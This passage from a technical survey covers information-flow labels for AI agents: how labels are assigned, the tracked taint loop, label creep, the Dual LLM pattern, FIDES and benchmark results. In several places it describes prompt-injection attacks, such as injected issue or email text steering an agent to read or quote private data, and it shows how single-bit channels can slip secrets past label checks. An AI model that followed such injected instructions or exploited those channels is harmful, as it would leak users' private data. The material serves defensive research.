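In May, Microsoft (2026) announced labels for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, using a design based on that of Costa and colleagues. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework looks first for a label on each item, then for an integrity label on the tool. If it finds neither, it combines the labels of the tool's inputs. This default works for a tool that summarises text, but a tool that looks things up can return a private answer to a public question, such as "What does Bob earn?", and the default would label that answer public.

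Tool output that still has no label is treated as untrusted and public by default. This fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality, although the documentation describes it simply as failing closed. If a developer forgets to label a payroll tool, the salaries count as public and the confidentiality check will allow them to be sent anywhere. The operator can change this default, and probably should for any agent that reads private data.

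### Asking a classifier

A program can also infer the label from the text. The simplest classifiers look for patterns such as card numbers. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compares 48 such patterns with a language model trained for the job. The patterns classified 52.7% of the test documents correctly, and the model 95.0%. The gap was small for passwords and other credentials, at 84% against 96%. The patterns scored 0% on confidential documents, against 100% for the model. They also scored 0% on medical text, against 68% for the model, because a diagnosis has no fixed format for a pattern to match.

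These scores depend heavily on the test material. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. The researchers first removed leftover classification markings from the text so that a model couldn't score well by reading the answer. The best model reached 89.14% accuracy. At that rate, an agent that reads ten documents has about a 68% chance of getting at least one wrong label, if the errors are independent. Some of those labels would be too strict and would only block something harmless.

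Labelling is also difficult because people disagree on the categories. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) presents a dataset of office tasks and the permissions they need. A person and a language model each rated the sensitivity of 60 tasks as low, medium or high, and they agreed on 60% of them. A review of the 24 disagreements found the person right in 17 cases and the model in 6, with one unclear. The paper excludes the ratings from its results as too subjective. A readers set avoids some of this vagueness because Carol either may or may not read a file, but that information is in the access list, not in the file's text.

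A wrong label on one document can affect many later decisions. In *Privacy Conductor* (2026), language models label 105 documents, and a fixed program then decides which of 24 agents may retrieve each one. Each label therefore affects 24 decisions, for a total of 2,520. Refusal is correct in 2,261 of them, so a program that refused every request would be right 89.7% of the time. An accuracy figure for such a system therefore means little without separate counts of leaks and needless refusals.

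### Carrying an explicit "unknown"

*APPA* marks unlabelled data as Unknown on arrival instead of guessing a label. The program resolves the label only when a check needs it. This approach borrows from gradual typing, which lets programmers add type declarations to a program bit by bit. Unknown has no place in the order between trusted and untrusted, since any position would be a guess.

The context's label then has two parts. L is the join of all the labels known so far, and U is the set of sources that still have none. In the notation used here, two such labels combine like this:

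(L₁, U₁) ⊔ (L₂, U₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, U₁ ∪ U₂)

Suppose Alice's assistant reads Bob's salary email and an unlabelled file called `notes.txt`. The context's label is then ({Alice, Bob}, {notes.txt}), and the assistant can keep working. When it tries to send Bob a summary, the program must determine who may read the notes. It runs a cast, a procedure (such as a classifier) that the operator has registered to turn an Unknown into a definite label.

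The operator has also set a ceiling for that cast, the most permissive label it may return. If the ceiling is {Alice, Bob, Carol}, there are several possible outcomes:

- The cast returns {Alice, Bob, Carol}. The summary's readers are still {Alice, Bob}, and it can go to Bob.
- The cast returns {Alice}. The program blocks the message.
- The cast returns "anyone". This is above the ceiling, so the program rejects the label and blocks the message.
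- The operator has registered no suitable cast. The program blocks the message.

This saves work, because the program doesn't have to classify data that no check needs. It also limits the damage a bad classifier can do. *APPA* includes a proof that a cast can't exceed its ceiling or loosen a label that is already known. The proof that gradual labelling is as safe as labelling everything in advance also assumes that every cast returns a label at least as strict as the correct one. If only Alice may read the notes but the classifier returns {Alice, Bob, Carol}, the label is within the ceiling and Bob gets the summary, although the ceiling still keeps the notes from Dan.

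### Wrong labels and ignored labels

A program can track labels perfectly and still leak data if a label was wrong at the start. If Bob's salary email comes in marked public, joining its label with the product plan's gives {Alice, Bob, Carol}. The check then approves sending Carol the summary containing the salaries, which is the leak in task 4. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the labels among the parts of the system that must be correct for any guarantee to hold.

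Labels copied from access lists inherit any mistakes in those lists. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much they can see. If a careless setting lets the whole company open a file of planned layoffs, the file's readers set will include every employee, and the label check will let the agent show the file to any of them.

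Many offices also mark documents with sensitivity labels such as "General" or "Confidential", which an agent might be able to reuse. In Microsoft's products, a label can encrypt a document and limit what readers do with it, but organisations can also apply labels that add no protection. If a user may view an encrypted document but not copy text from it, Copilot won't summarise the document and can only offer a link.

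Microsoft's guidance for administrators lists many cases where these labels don't carry over to Copilot. Items in a team or site don't inherit its label, so messages from a team marked "Confidential" appear in Copilot without that label. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats, labels from other organisations or labels on data from outside connectors. A label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date, time or recipients, so if a user asks what meetings they have on Monday, the answer is unlabelled.

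The same guidance describes a gap in Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a shared Teams channel. It checks whether the person asking may see a document, but not whether everyone else in the channel may, even though they all see the answer. In terms of reader sets, it compares the label with only one of the recipients. Microsoft warns the person asking and lets administrators turn the agent off.

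In early 2026, Copilot also failed to act on labels that were present. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential even where customers had set policies to prevent it. The fault, first detected on 21 January, affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes an advisory in which Microsoft blamed "a code issue". In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that users had written the emails themselves, that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see, and that the company had deployed a fix worldwide.

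Those statements describe labelled text reaching the assistant when it should have been kept out, not a leak to an outsider. The labels were present, but the code that should have acted on them had an error.

Unlabelled files need a different control. Microsoft plans one that would keep them out of answers from its Cowork assistant if a classifier has already found them sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The estimated release is January 2027.

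### The rules behind the labels

Labels can vary with each email or file, but somebody still has to decide in advance how to assign them. GitHub's system puts these decisions in components called guards, one for each data source. For example, the GitHub guard contains the rule that a collaborator's review comment counts as approved. The program that enforces the policy only compares labels without interpreting them, so a developer can add another source, such as the project tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing that program.

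Dynamic labelling therefore still depends on fixed rules, but they apply to the individual items a tool returns rather than to the whole tool. For example, the operator decides that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, instead of marking everything from `read_mail` as confidential. Doshi and colleagues point out that labels take a lot of work to obtain, whether people assign them by hand or a program infers them from where the data came from, and can still be inconsistent. Where nobody has written such rules, Microsoft suggests inferring labels from what is known about the tool, for example by marking everything private if the tool requires a login. Every email in Alice's mailbox would then get the same fixed label.

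Even a sensible rule can assign the wrong label. Under the rule for email, the readers of Alice's newsletter are Alice and its publisher, although anyone may read it. The program would stop her from forwarding it to Dan, which blocks tasks 1 and 5. Her operator can add an exception that makes all mail from the publisher's address public, but an invoice sent to Alice from that address would then be labelled public too.

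## Carrying labels through the model's context

Suppose the labels on Alice's data are correct when the data arrives, and the newsletter is marked public. The program puts the newsletter and Bob's salary email into one context, and the model writes a new message. That message didn't come from a file or mailbox, so it has no access list to determine who may read it. The program has to give it a label before the assistant can send it.

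### The tracked loop

The simplest method is what Costa and colleagues call the basic planner with taint tracking. The planner is the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next, and taint tracking means passing labels from inputs to whatever a program computes from them. The basic planner keeps one label for the entire context. It works like this:

1. The conversation starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The program normally labels both trusted and public.
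2. When a new message arrives, the program adds it to the conversation and joins its label with the context label.
3. When the model responds, its response inherits the context label. If the response is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit the label too.
4. Before making the call, the program checks these labels against the tool's policy. It makes the call only if the check passes.
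5. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label. The program then returns to step 2.

Step 5 includes the arguments because results often repeat them. If the assistant searches a database for a salary figure, the figure will probably appear in the results, even if the database is public.

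The program does all of this without relying on the model, so an injected instruction that changes which call the model requests can't change the label on that request.

In task 4, Alice asks for a summary of the product plan and the salary email, addressed to Carol. The context label changes as follows:

| Event | Who may read the context afterwards |
|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | Anyone |
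| `read_file` returns the plan | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| `read_mail` returns Bob's email | Alice, Bob |
| The model requests `send_mail` to Carol | Alice, Bob |

The summary inherits the label {Alice, Bob}. Carol is not in that set, so the program blocks the message. The program would allow the same summary to go to Bob, as in task 3.

Because of the default in step 1, the program will treat a salary that Alice types into her own request as public unless the operator has chosen a stricter starting label.

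Microsoft worked with GitHub to add an experimental version of this loop to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The agent updates a context label after every tool result and attaches it to every call. So far it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

### Why everything gets the same label

In ordinary code, a line such as `c := a + b` shows that `c` depends only on `a` and `b`, so a program can work out the label of `c` exactly. This doesn't work for a language model, because any part of the context may have affected any word of the response. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) list "flow arithmetic", their term for the rules for combining labels, as an open challenge for language models. They write that, for now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels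 of all the inputs.

Searching the output for copied text would not solve this. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which adapts taint tracking to agents, distinguishes two ways data can affect a model's output. In explicit propagation, fragments of the data appear in the output, perhaps in altered form. In implicit propagation, the data leads the agent to produce an output that contains none of it. A text search can miss a paraphrase of Bob's email, and it will find nothing if the email only affected the decision to write.

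The join is safe because it can be wrong in only one direction. Suppose the context contains n items with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and the response really depends on only some of them, a set S. The correct label is the join over S, and it can't be stricter than the join over everything:

⊔ᵢ∈S ℓᵢ ⊑ ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The program may therefore block a harmless message, but it won't overlook an input and approve a harmful one as a result. Several groups have tried to estimate S and use a looser label, which makes this less certain.

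### The tracked loop on the six tasks

For this tally, the assistant opens only the messages and files that each task needs, and the program checks only confidentiality.

| Task | Context label at the last call | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter to Dan | Anyone | Dan | Finishes |
| 2. Plan summary to Carol | Alice, Bob, Carol | Carol | Finishes |
| 3. Plan and salary summary to Bob | Alice, Bob | Bob | Finishes |
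| 4. The same summary to Carol | Alice, Bob | Carol | Leak stopped |
| 5. Reply to Bob, then newsletter to Dan | Alice, Bob | Dan | Reply sent, newsletter blocked |
| 6. Plan text inside a web address | Alice, Bob, Carol | Whoever runs the web server | Leak stopped |

The loop stops both leaks and finishes three of the four safe tasks. In task 5, the salary email restricts the context's permitted recipients to Alice and Bob before the assistant reads the newsletter. The assistant therefore can't send the newsletter to Dan, although it contains nothing from that email.

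The best fixed rule for these tasks did equally well on this count, but it would have let an assistant forward Bob's email to Carol if the assistant hadn't opened a file. The tracked loop blocks that message too, because it checks who may read the email, not which tools the assistant used earlier. For the same reason, it can distinguish task 3 from task 4.

The result is worse if the operator also wants protection from injected instructions. Costa and colleagues describe a second policy, which lets the assistant take a consequential action only while its context is trusted. Every email in Alice's inbox counts as untrusted, so the assistant couldn't send anything after reading one, and only task 2 would finish. In their experiments, this planner completed about half as many office tasks with the policy checks on as with them off.

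### How labels creep

The failure in task 5 is a small case of label creep, the build-up of restrictive labels until the program blocks harmless actions. It follows directly from the loop. If Cₙ is the context label after n items, then:

Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ⊔ ℓₙ₊₁, so Cₙ ⊑ Cₙ₊₁

For readers sets, the people who may receive a message are those allowed to read every item so far:

Rₙ = R(ℓ₁) ∩ R(ℓ₂) ∩ … ∩ R(ℓₙ)

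Nobody who has dropped out of this set can return, even if the model never uses the restrictive item again.

This can happen after only two emails. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to answer one email from Bob and one from Carol, each sent only to her. It reads Bob's email and replies to him. It then reads Carol's, and the context label becomes {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}. From then on the assistant can write only to Alice, so it can't reply to Carol about her own message.

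The decline is usually slower with documents. Suppose each file the assistant opens has a 90% chance of being readable by a particular colleague, independently of the other files. The chance that the colleague may still receive a message after n files is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten files and 12% after twenty. Files in a real project tend to have the same readers, so these figures are too low for a session that stays within one shared folder. If every file there has the same set of readers, opening more of them doesn't make the label more restrictive.

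The order of the tasks also matters, because each check uses the context's label at the time of the call. The final label is the same in either order, but if Alice had asked for the newsletter first and the reply to Bob second, both messages would have gone out, since the context would still have been public when the assistant wrote to Dan.

A new session starts with a fresh context, but the labels on stored data remain. If the assistant reads Bob's email and adds a line to Alice's to-do list, the list gets the label {Alice, Bob}. A later session inherits that label as soon as it reads the list. In SPA, Girrens and Wang also keep labels on stored results, so that a later request can't use earlier confidential or untrusted data as if it were new and harmless.

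### What the loop guarantees

If the labels and recipient lists are correct and every call goes through the check, everyone who receives a message is allowed to read everything the assistant had read when it wrote that message.

Costa and colleagues express the guarantee as explicit secrecy, which they define by comparing two versions of the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ agree on everything public and differ only in their secrets, written d₁ =ᴸ d₂. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls in a particular run. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if:

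d₁ =ᴸ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

Repeating the same calls with different secrets must leave the public data the same. This requirement assumes an observer who can see every change to public data and a deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input.

Explicit secrecy only compares runs that follow the same path. A different secret might have led the model to call other tools, or none, and the definition doesn't compare what an observer would see in those two runs.

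Suppose Alice tells the assistant to thank Bob if his email says the pay rises went through, and otherwise to do nothing. Bob may read his own email, so the thank-you note passes the check. Dan works for the firm that relays Alice's mail and can see who writes to whom, but not what they write. If he knows about Alice's instruction, he can infer whether the rises went through from whether a message is sent to Bob, which leaks one bit of information.

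One leaked bit is often harmless, but an attacker could arrange for several. Ten independent choices about whether to send can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, enough to reveal a salary to within a narrow range.

Noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because it would ban nearly all outward calls once the agent might have read a secret. For Alice, that amounts to the strictest fixed rule, under which none of her four safe tasks finished.

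*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) nevertheless proves a form of noninterference for agents. It defines a formal language for agent conversations and gives a computer-checked proof that programs in the language have this property. The proof covers random model outputs by comparing how likely each public output is under different secrets. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from a program that fails to finish. The language also includes a controlled exception for reclassifying information, which the proof treats separately. The result shows that a stronger guarantee than explicit secrecy is possible, but an agent with this property still can't let a secret decide whether it sends a public message, except through the controlled exception.

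### Checking during the run and before it

The choice between checking a program while it runs and analysing it beforehand is much older than language models. Sabelfeld and Russo's *From dynamic to static and back* showed that the two methods give the same assurance for simple programs in which each variable keeps one label throughout. The run-time check also accepts more programs, because it ignores dangerous code that a particular run never reaches.

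In 2010, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, showed that this advantage disappears when labels can change during the run, as an agent's context label does. Their example is a program of a few lines, in which `secret` is either 0 or 1:

```
public := 1; temp := 0
if secret = 1 then temp := 1
if temp ≠ 1 then public := 0
```

A simple run-time monitor labels a variable secret when the program changes it inside a test that involves a secret. The two possible runs go like this:

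| | `secret` is 1 | `secret` is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First test | `temp` becomes 1, and its label becomes secret | Nothing happens, so `temp` stays 0 and public |
| Second test | Nothing happens | `public` becomes 0 |
| Result | `public` is 1, labelled public | `public` is 0, labelled public |

In both runs, `public` ends up equal to `secret`, but the monitor labels it public. The monitor makes its mistake when `secret` is 0. Leaving `temp` unchanged reveals the secret, but the monitor only updates labels when a variable changes.

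An agent can leak in the same way through a file. Suppose the assistant keeps a scratch file that only Alice can open. It contains the digit 0, which the program has labelled public because nothing secret went into it. In one session, Alice tells the assistant to change the digit to 1 if Bob's email reports pay rises. In a later session, the assistant tries to send the digit to Dan. If there were rises, the file has the label {Alice, Bob}, and the program blocks the message. If there were none, the assistant didn't change the file, so its label is still public and Dan receives a 0. He can tell the two cases apart, although every label followed the rules of the tracked loop.

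Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no monitor that examines only the instructions a run carries out can both prevent all leaks of this kind and accept every program that a standard analysis would accept before the program runs. Their proof compares a leaky program with two harmless variants. One differs from the leaky program only in a branch that is skipped when the secret is 1, and the other only in a branch that is skipped when the secret is 0. The analysis accepts both variants, so an equally permissive monitor must accept them too. But the monitor can't distinguish either run of the leaky program from a run of a harmless variant, so it must accept the leaky program as well.

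A monitor can avoid this by blocking more. For Alice, the program could forbid the assistant from changing any public-labelled file once the assistant's context is confidential. Russo and Sabelfeld propose a hybrid monitor. When a program's choice depends on a secret, the monitor also analyses the branch the program didn't take and raises the label of every variable that branch would have changed.

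The hybrid method needs the code for the branch that did not run. The tracked loop has no such code, because nobody can list what the model would have done if Bob's email had contained different words.

SPA makes those branches available to the checker because its model writes the whole plan in advance. The plan is in a small language with explicit conditions and loops, and the checker tracks both the data each step uses and the conditions that decide whether it runs. If a plan forwards the newsletter to Dan only when Bob's email reports pay rises, the checker can trace that decision to Bob's email and reject the plan. It could also approve task 5, since the plan would show that forwarding the newsletter uses nothing from Bob's email.

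Girrens and Wang call the planner once per request and show it neither the tools' results nor the checker's verdict, because an attacker could use repeated planning to steer the agent. This makes a request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox" hard to plan in advance. On AgentDojo, with no attack under way, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without its label checks and 29.0% with them. With the checks on, no injection attack in the main test succeeded. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost tasks to the integrity rule, which rejects plans that use outside data in actions requiring trusted input, even though many ordinary tasks need such plans.

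### Fixed tags with a session label

The tracked loop needs a label on each piece of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a compromise that requires less tracking. It keeps fixed labels on the tools and adds a session label that changes as the agent works.

SAMOS runs in a gateway that all calls between the agent and its MCP servers must pass through. A tool's developer or the operator gives each tool two tags, which rate the confidentiality of the data it reads and of the places it writes to as high or low. Optional tags list what else the tool needs, such as particular folders, network addresses or programs. A session starts low unless the user marks it high, and each call then updates the session's level.

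The evaluation is a case study of the GitHub attack described earlier. It doesn't measure how many attacks the gateway stops or how many tasks it keeps the agent from completing. The call that lists the public repository's issues marks the session as low. When the injected instruction leads the agent to try to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the call because it would read a high source from a low session.

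The tracked loop, by contrast, would let the agent read the private repository, then raise the context label and block the public post. Blocking the read keeps the private data out of the context, so a later mistake can't reveal it. But it would also stop an agent that reads a public bug report and then needs to read private code, even if the agent will write only to the private repository.

The case study depends on knowing that the repository is private, but GitHub's file-reading tool can open files in both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return the repository's confidentiality with each result, which would make the label dynamic, or the developer could split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. With one fixed tag per tool, opening the newsletter would raise the confidentiality level of Alice's session as much as opening Bob's email.

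The thesis also suggests starting a separate low session with another agent to get public information during a confidential session. Each agent then has its own context and label.

### Spreading the work over several agents

If one agent reads Bob's email and another handles the newsletter, the newsletter agent's context stays public and task 5 can finish. Splitting the work helps only if the agents don't pass each other confidential data, but agents that cooperate on a task usually have to exchange some information.

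In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread in such groups. The simulation uses no language model and covers more than 9,000 tasks, each a randomly generated set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator distributes the calls among the agents, marks some as sensitive, and passes results along the links between agents. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives or relays a sensitive result, gets a high label and keeps it for the rest of the task.

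The study measures loss as a share of tool calls:

loss = calls that bring in sensitive data or run under a high label ÷ all calls

The researchers compared nine arrangements of agents, including a ring, a star with a central coordinator, a hierarchy of managers, and a mesh in which every agent links directly to every other. For each task they also built an ideal network that links exactly the agents that need each other's results.

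Labels spread less in arrangements with denser links. The rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and loss was as strong as -0.96. This is because agents without a direct link have to send data through others, and each relay picks up the high label. In a star, for example, the coordinator soon has the high label and can pass it on with later messages.

The correlation covers only nine arrangements and reflects how they rank, not how much they differ. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star's loss was about 5 percentage points above the ideal network's, the hierarchy's about 4 and the ring's about 3. The mesh matched the ideal, so replacing a star with a mesh in that setting would bring a modest gain.

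Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, also reduced the loss, and did better than random allocation in every arrangement. Using more agents helped too, because each new context is another place that a label might not reach. However, more agents mean more links to watch. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. The researchers use the number of links as a rough measure of security overhead, and suggest sparser random networks as a compromise.

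No arrangement removed the loss, because even in the ideal network an agent that needs a sensitive result has to receive it, and the agent's later calls then count as high. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can't replace declassification, the deliberate, authorised loosening of a label.

The simulation can't show how much useful work a real group of agents would lose. Its agents never choose their own tools, but a real agent might open an unnecessary file or copy a whole conversation to a colleague who needed one line of it. The random tasks also lack the structure of office work, where the same few people often have access to everything a job requires. The researchers plan to measure real workloads next.

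The measure is also an imperfect proxy for usefulness, because it counts calls made under a high label whether or not a policy would block them. In Alice's task 3, the assistant reads the plan and the salary email and sends Bob a summary. All three calls count as high, so the loss is 100% even though Bob gets his summary. The loss is also 100% in task 5, where the newsletter never reaches Dan.

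## Keeping sensitive data out of the planning model's context

In the tracked loop, task 5 fails because the planner reads Bob's salary email, and everything it writes afterwards carries the email's label. The planner needs only the information that Bob wrote and that a reply must go back to him, because another model can draft the reply. The program around the agent can store the email in a named variable and show the planner only the name. The context label then stays the same, so the newsletter can still go to Dan.

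### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this arrangement as a defence against prompt injection. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the text and passes it around. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

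1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model receives neither the email nor the summary. The summary is withheld because the quarantined model may repeat instructions injected into the email. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

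Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also get the quarantined model to write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into a website.

The pattern also has no rule about who may receive the contents of a variable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study with computer-checked definitions, gives an example in which a fixed plan sends a reply based on an email and some private notes. Without changing the plan, an instruction hidden in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. The study then adds labels that mark any answer drawn from the private notes as private too, which gives the program a reason to refuse to send it.

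### Variables on the six tasks

With labelled variables, Alice's assistant handles task 5 like this:

| Step | What the planner sees | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes her request | The request | Anyone |
| `read_mail` returns Bob's email | The name `$mail` | Anyone |
| The quarantined model drafts a reply to `$mail` | The name `$reply` | Anyone |
| `send_mail` sends `$reply` to Bob | The name `$receipt` | Anyone |
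| `read_mail` returns the newsletter | The newsletter | Anyone |
| `send_mail` sends the newsletter to Dan | A confirmation | Anyone |

The draft inherits the label {Alice, Bob} from the email, so it may go to Bob. The mail server's confirmation could repeat part of the message, so it inherits the same label and the program hides it from the planner too. The newsletter is public, and nothing in the planner's context restricts where the newsletter can go.

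For the other tasks, the program again checks the label of the text in each argument:

| Task | Who may read the outgoing text | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter to Dan | Anyone | Dan | Finishes |
| 2. Plan summary to Carol | Alice, Bob, Carol | Carol | Finishes |
| 3. Plan and salary summary to Bob | Alice, Bob | Bob | Finishes |
| 4. The same summary to Carol | Alice, Bob | Carol | Leak stopped |
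| 5. Reply to Bob, then newsletter to Dan | Alice, Bob; then anyone | Bob; then Dan | Finishes |
| 6. Plan text inside a web address | Alice, Bob, Carol | Whoever runs the web server | Leak stopped |

Both leaks stop and all four safe tasks finish, which neither the fixed rules nor the tracked loop achieved. Finishing the tasks depends on the planner using the variables correctly. If it opens `$mail` to read Bob's message itself, the context label becomes {Alice, Bob} and the newsletter can't go out. If it confuses the names and tries to send `$reply` to Dan, the program blocks the call. These mistakes leave a task unfinished but don't reveal salaries, because the labels stay with the stored text and the planner can't change them.

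Variables also help if the operator wants protection from injected instructions. Under that requirement, the tracked loop could finish only task 2. All of Alice's mail is untrusted, so the program would hide the newsletter from the planner too, and the planner would choose every tool and recipient from Alice's request alone. All four safe tasks could then finish if the policy accepts untrusted text in message bodies. An attacker could still affect that text, for example by making the quarantined model write a misleading reply, but couldn't change who receives it.

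### What FIDES hides

FIDES is a planner that Costa and colleagues built around labelled variables. The Dual LLM pattern hides all untrusted content from the privileged model. FIDES hides a value only if showing it would make the context label more restrictive. For a value v with label ℓ and a context with label C:

- If ℓ ⊑ C, the planner sees v.
- Otherwise, the program stores v and its label in a new variable, and the planner sees the variable's name.

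The program applies this test to each labelled part of a tool's result. If the context is trusted and a stranger's email arrives, the planner can see the authenticated sender's address and the time of receipt, with variable names in place of the subject and body. This gives the planner more information than replacing the whole message with a single variable name would.

The program decides whether to hide data based on what the context already contains. Suppose the assistant has opened an email that only Alice and Bob may read. The program adds a second email with the same permitted readers directly to the context, because doing so doesn't change who may read the context. It puts an email that only Alice and Carol may read into a variable, because adding that email to the context would leave Alice as the only permitted reader.

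When the planner requests a tool call, the program replaces each variable name with the stored text, which keeps its own label. In the tracked loop, the call and all its arguments share the context's label. In FIDES they can differ, as in the reply to Bob:

| Part of the call | Where it comes from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice of `send_mail` | Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
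| The recipient, Bob | Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The body, `$reply` | Bob's email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |

A policy can then require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, but allow an untrusted message body if the recipient is permitted to read it.

The planner can use hidden text through two tools. The first, `inspect`, copies a variable into the context and raises the context label to match. The second, `query_llm`, sends the quarantined model a question about one or more variables. The program stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of the variables in the question.

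### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

All four of Alice's safe tasks suit this method, because her request already determines which tools to call and who gets the result. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve a task when the stored data is d, leaving out queries to the model. An action sequence consists of tool calls and a final response, and its arguments can be variable names. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

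⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

Some of these tasks don't require any model to read the data. For example, the planner can send three emails to a colleague on Slack by fetching them and passing on the variable. Other tasks need the quarantined model, such as to summarise the emails first, but the sequence of calls still doesn't depend on what the emails contain.

In a data-dependent task, the right sequence of actions varies with the data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The planner can't tell from a variable's name whether to create the event. It could open the emails, but then any attacker's text in them would enter its context.

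FIDES addresses this by limiting the information that reaches the planner. The planner queries the quarantined model on whether the emails contain a meeting request and restricts the answer to true or false. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, enforces this. The planner then opens only that answer. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool unopened. With a multiple-choice answer, the planner could choose between actions such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email.

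A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits. Neither has room for an instruction such as "forward the payroll file". The label records the limit by adding a type to the usual security label:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂)

Here μ is the type. True-or-false is below a list of options, which is below free text. A policy could let the planner create a calendar event after reading an untrusted true-or-false answer, but not after reading untrusted free text.

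An attacker can still falsify the quarantined model's answer. An email could make the model report a nonexistent meeting request, which would add an unwanted event to the calendar. The planner has chosen the possible actions in advance, so the attacker can only influence which one it takes.

The limit protects confidentiality less than it may seem to. The join of two true-or-false types is still true-or-false, so the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has opened. Single bits add up, as they did with the choices about whether to send a message. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any salary below a million to the nearest unit. A policy that treats short answers as harmless would also need to limit how many the planner can read.

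### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They ran each user task with every injection task from the same setting, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools are available. The 2025 results are for GPT-4o and o1, which are now well out of date.

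With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and following the instructions inside. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's scorer recorded three successes, but the researchers examined them by hand and rejected them. The scorer sometimes counts a forbidden call as a success even if the program blocked it. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as making the assistant recommend a particular place to visit, because FIDES isn't meant to prevent those.

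Completion rates show what the protection cost. These are means over the four settings, with no attack under way and each setting given equal weight:

| Planner | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, no checks | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| Variables only | 46.5% | 45.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic tracked planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. It still completed fewer tasks than the unprotected planner, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 points with o1.

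The paper reports that with the checks off, hiding data leaves FIDES 6.3 percentage points behind the basic planner with o1 and 23.7 points behind with GPT-4o. GPT-4o often failed to use the quarantined model, even though it could do so correctly. It also confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels that contained untrusted data, although the request already named the right channel.

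The variables-only planner can't read or query a variable's contents, so it should complete only the simplest tasks. Some of its successes with GPT-4o were guesses. For example, it recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings. It scored much lower with o1, possibly because o1 guessed less.

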